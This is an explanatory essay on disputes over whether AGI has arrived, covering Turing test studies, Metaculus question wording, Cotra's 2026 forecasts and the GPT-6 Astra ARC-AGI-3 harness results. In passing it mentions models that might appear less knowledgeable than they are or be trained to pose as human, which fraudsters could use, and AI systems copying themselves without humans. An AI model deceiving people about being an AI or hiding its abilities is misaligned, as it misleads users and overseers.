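For the follow-up, the researchers tripled the time limit to 15 minutes and recruited 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they tested GPT-5 instead. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. This is good evidence that the five-minute limit doesn't explain the original result. But the follow-up had no undergraduates, who had been the better judges, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life.

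### Did the sceptics retreat?

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the 2025 results by saying that fooling people for a few minutes is different from fooling "a trained judge for hours". He added that he wouldn't care much about a stronger pass either, because the test measures human gullibility.

Marcus's earlier writing counts against the charge that he moved the goalposts. He had made the same argument in *The New Yorker* in 2014, writing that an untrained judge could easily mistake Goostman for a person, but that its evasions were obvious to anyone who knew how such programs worked. He also cites Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the Turing test was not a sensible goal for AI.

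His explanation of the pass is only partly convincing. The persona prompt clearly mattered, since it doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. But he also says that ChatGPT loses to ELIZA without it, and only GPT-4o did, by two percentage points. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt scored higher than ELIZA, though not significantly. Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply by identifying itself as an AI. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result when the machine has to seem more human than a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so on their own.

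The transcripts support a better explanation. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. In 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence would have given it away, but a modern model may have to appear less knowledgeable than it is. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. That is a good reason to give a pass less weight as evidence of AGI, but it doesn't show that the models lacked reasoning ability, since the judges rarely tested it.

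Marcus's candidate for a result that would count is success at the "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014, in which a system would have to follow television programmes and answer questions about them. In 2025 he was willing to bet that no current system would come close to human performance. This is a real commitment, but nobody has fully built the test, which Marcus thinks might cost $25 million to $50 million. He also says only that success would impress him, so he could accept that a system had passed and still deny that it was AGI.

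William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI has passed "the" Turing test, because there are many such tests. He distinguishes *credulous* judges, ordinary people having a friendly conversation, from *incredulous* ones, experts who probe for missing abilities. Language models have passed with credulous judges but generally not with incredulous ones. Rapaport predicted in 2000 that a machine would eventually pass partly because people tend to treat whatever they interact with as human.

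Rapaport would object to the check on how a system passed. He argues that a judge sees only the output, and that we don't inspect people's neurons before calling them intelligent. This is a fair point about judging a conversation, but how a system passed may help a forecaster predict what it will do on other tasks. His incredulous judges are also a problem, because they compare the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human. Many real people would fail that comparison, so experts could keep the standard out of reach without announcing a change.

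The best evidence for a retreat comes from Turing. He specified an average interrogator in 1950, and in 1952 he said that the jury "should not be expert about machines". A critic who accepted his test and now insists on expert judges has made it harder. The same goes for anyone who cited machines' failure to pass as evidence that they weren't intelligent, and discovered only in 2025 that the test was about gullibility. Such people probably exist, but the charge needs their names and their earlier words. The demands themselves have different histories:

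| Demand | Who had made it before March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison with a human | Turing, 1950 |
| Searching questions on any subject | Dennett, 1985 |
| A different goal or test | Hayes and Ford, 1995; Marcus, 2014 |
| Hours of conversation | Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 |
| Judges who understand chatbots | Marcus, 2014, by implication |
| No coaching in how to seem human | None of these critics; the 2002 rules allow invented life stories |
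| Judges with practice and rewards for accuracy | None of these critics; Jones and Bergen suggest it as further research |

Most of the demands in the 2025 argument are therefore old. The complaint about coaching seems to be the newest, although Kurzweil made a similar objection to Goostman's persona.

### Disputes without bad faith

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived can also grow when nobody has changed their standard. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region with vague borders. Travellers far away can agree that it lies ahead. As they get closer, they start to disagree about whether they have entered it, because each already had a slightly different border in mind, which didn't matter from a distance.

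Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that AI systems may meet one definition of AGI years before another because their abilities are very uneven. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, systems might have met all the common definitions at about the same time. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, likewise observes that people often defend "AGI is here" and "AGI is decades away" with overlapping evidence.

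The term was already vague in 2007, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, the editors of an early book on AGI, wrote that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term. Anyone who tracks only the stricter demands will miss that some later changes made the standard easier to meet. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

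Disagreement about AGI does not by itself show that AGI is close. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an essay from January 2025, argues that it does, because "AGI" has lost its meaning in the way that "Let's go to New York!" does when you are already in Times Square. One reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, and that by this logic it must be upon us. A vague definition can explain why people argue more when they reach the thing it describes, but people also argue about things that are far away or don't exist.

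A concept's vagueness does not excuse someone who agreed to a precise test for it in advance. If a computer passes under the 2002 rules before 2030, Kapor will lose the bet even if he thinks the machine understands nothing. He could still argue that the test was poor, but he would have to explain why he agreed to it.

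## How questions are settled when wording and intent disagree

A forecasting question can stay open long after many readers consider it settled. The weakly general AI question opened in January 2020, and in late October 2026 Metaculus still listed it as unresolved, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of 3 September 2027. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than the SAT.

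### Where the four criteria stand

Two of the criteria now look easy to meet. A system that can solve every olympiad problem should reach the 75th percentile in school mathematics. GPT-4 fell 2.5 points short of the required 90% on WinoGrande in 2023, and today's much stronger models would very probably pass.

The Turing test is harder to settle because the organisers of the Loebner Prize ended the contest after holding it without judges in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes finals in which four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a bot that fooled half the judges won silver. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted 15 minutes and their judges were not experts, so GPT-5's 59% win rate is encouraging but doesn't meet that standard.

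A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved "Ambiguous" in March 2025, presumably because the prize had ended. The weakly general AI question is less vulnerable to the prize's end because it accepts any test of the same type, and someone could organise a new one.

A capable model might fail a new contest for reasons unrelated to ability. Developers train their models to admit to being AIs and to refuse dangerous requests. If a judge asked how to make a chemical weapon, a stiff lecture in reply would reveal that the respondent was a machine. Jones and Bergen's experiments suggested that knowing too much can also reveal this. A developer could train a version to pretend to be human, but would have little commercial reason to do so, and such a model would be useful to fraudsters.

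Montezuma's Revenge is probably the main obstacle to resolving the question. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question "seems resolved in spirit" as of 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared, and that the game keeps it open. This interprets the question's spirit too loosely, because GPT-3 wrote text and Agent57 played Atari games, so together they would fail the "unified" clause.

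Specialised programs can explore all 24 rooms, but slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two search programs that each reached the last room in about 60% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, 42 million frames would be about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the 100 hours allowed. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 rooms, so finishing it isn't enough either.

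There is less evidence about general models. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 20 Atari games, pausing the action while the model chose its moves. Programs trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where such programs were available. But the 20 games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, the models were older than GPT-6 Astra, and runs of 30 seconds can't show what a model would learn in 100 hours. By late October, no developer had convinced Metaculus that a general model had explored all 24 rooms within the limit, though perhaps no leading lab has seriously tried.

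### A change to the rules

The question's wording has changed since it opened. A copy from March 2023 allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, while a copy from March 2026 has no such limit.

There was a good case for removing the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, and training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten of these exams. Strict enforcement might have permanently disqualified every leading model, regardless of its abilities. But removing the limit also removed some protection against memorised answers.

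It also changed the question for people who had already forecast, some of whom may have chosen late dates because of the limit. They could update, but Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands, so their earlier entries now count towards an easier question than the one they answered. The change matters little if the administrators would have ignored the limit, because the game and the Turing test were likely to be the last conditions met anyway. If they would have enforced it, whether the question can ever resolve may depend on the change. To make such a change fairly, a question writer should date it, explain it and tell everyone who has forecast. If the change is large, it's better to open a new question.

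### Why the median moved

The median forecast on Anthony's question was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, October 2027 by late October 2025, and April 2028 by March 2026. By October 2026 it had moved earlier, to September 2027.

It's tempting to read the first three figures as a loss of confidence in AI. They need not mean that, although this is an interpretation, since a median comes without reasons. In August 2025 the community put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026, 50% on dates before 19 April 2027 and 75% on dates before 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly those odds and January 2026 arrived without a qualifying system. They should discard the first 25% and rescale the rest, so their new median is the date that used to have 62.5% of the probability before it:

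25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%.

If the probability was spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that date is in November 2028. If more of it fell early in that period, the date is earlier. The actual median in March 2026 was April 2028, so the passage of time might explain the whole delay, even if nobody changed their mind about the pace of AI. Some forecasters may also have decided that the tests would take a long time to arrange.

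The October 2026 forecast gives a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, even though those dates had already passed. Some of that probability may come from old entries that nobody updated. But it can also be sensible, because the official date can be earlier than the ruling. Someone who thinks a model released in early September already qualifies should put probability on that date.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

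In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from AI, named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task that she gave about an 80% chance and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | August verdict | 20% task | August verdict |
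|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
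| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

The wording of Cotra's mathematics forecast required an AI to write a paper "from scratch". By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and she assumed that her forecast had been beaten. When she posted this online, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper unaided. She agreed that this made the result ambiguous, but she judged the forecast beaten in spirit because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it.

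Her account of what she meant is believable, and she wasn't protecting her forecast, since the verdict makes AI progress look faster than she had predicted. But she isn't a neutral judge, because the verdict fits her wider concern that AI could soon begin improving itself very rapidly.

The choice affects the total. On Cotra's odds, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at an even pace. If the visual novel counts as done, the strict score was three, which is on schedule, and her reading raises it to four, which is ahead. Ten tasks are too few for this to prove much. Her estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted is also based on how clearly AI had beaten some of them.

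She also had a reason not to read too much into the early successes. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. When a computer can check an answer, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. That's much harder with a wedding, where the caterer may cancel and the couple may not know what they want until they see it. People who write forecasting questions need events they can check, so they may keep picking the tasks that AI will do first. This can happen even if no developer trains for the question.

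### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, announcing in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". At a press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was more direct in an interview that AGI Society quotes, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang, whose company made the chips that trained Astra, posted that AGI had arrived.

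ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all the games. It ran Astra with two *harnesses*, a harness being the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and inputs during a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

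| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at full effort. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about how the same two memory features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

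Which score is right depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for ranking models because it gives every lab's model the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who didn't have to forget their reasoning between moves. A widely shared comparison mistakenly mixed the two. It set Astra's 99.9% in the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness alone, there was still a large rise, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

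ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. This was not a new standard, because it had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It did admit that it had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people to solve the games. Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

By mid-November ARC Prize was listing scores between 97% and 100% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and was already working on its next generation of tests. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but this definition doesn't specify which test would be enough.

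Marcus agreed that the result was impressive but not that it proved AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspected that the model would struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He asked whether it could do any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

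The consultancy Forrester thinks this raises the bar. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of "moving the goalposts of AGI out toward superintelligence". Forrester objects that Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult, and then turned to the harder tasks in his bet. But the bet predates that definition by most of a year, so he didn't invent it in response to Astra. Forrester's objection to the bet's difficulty is more convincing, because one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do. Marcus has endorsed two standards that differ greatly in difficulty, and a system could meet one and fail the other.

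Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025, so it can fairly say that it didn't adjust them for Astra, but its standard is low. To reach the first of its four stages, a system must carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions using memory and self-criticism. But it only has to do this within a specific domain and under close supervision, which leaves out much of what people mean by "general".

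The opposite charge, that companies lowered the bar, fits Huang best. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could build a company worth $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his September post didn't mention this standard. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and he plainly did, though that doesn't make him wrong.

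Brockman's case is less clear. He gave a personal opinion and didn't retract the definition in OpenAI's charter, but he also didn't show that Astra met it. That definition is about economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of previously proposed tests. The evidence for two of them, the Turing test and a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, came from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. AGI Society noted that the proof was still open to independent scrutiny.

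### Choosing a way to settle

Strict wording lets forecasters know in advance what will count. It works badly when something the wording relies on disappears, as the Loebner Prize did, or when a condition, such as doing well at an old Atari game, no longer interests the people who could meet it.

A judge of intent can correct such accidents, but then people have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the event. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, followed a bet between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written about whether the "technical capability" would exist at the end of 2025. Traders wondered whether that would include a model that appeared after the contest and then solved the contest problems without having seen them. One trader offered an opinion but said the decision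 was up to the two bettors. Cotra's judgement of her own forecasts has a further weakness, because only she can know what she was thinking in January.

An expert panel depends less on one person's memory, but somebody has to choose the experts. In the Metaculus question, the author picks two and casts the third vote himself. Experts also disagree about what AGI means. If Marcus and Brockman sat on a panel with one other person, the verdict would mostly depend on that person's definition.

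Using several proxies at once makes it harder for a system to pass by a trick, but the number it must pass matters. Suppose a general system has a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks. It will pass all ten only 35% of the time, and at least eight 93% of the time. A rule like Marcus and Brundage's therefore tolerates a badly chosen task, while one such task can delay a positive resolution of the Metaculus question. But the more tolerant rule also lets weaker systems pass more often. A system with a 50% chance on each task passes all ten about 0.1% of the time and at least eight 5.5% of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which they rarely are in practice.

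Some people would rather drop the concept. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". In Planned Obsolescence she proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead, meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz and make chips. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. This is much more concrete than AGI, but she expects a confusing period in which humans still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them, which can't be tested directly.

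Microsoft's contract with OpenAI tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but from April 2026 the contract used fixed dates instead. Fixed dates suit two companies that need to know when their obligations end, because neither can gain by arguing over a definition, but they don't help a forecaster who wants to know when AGI will arrive.
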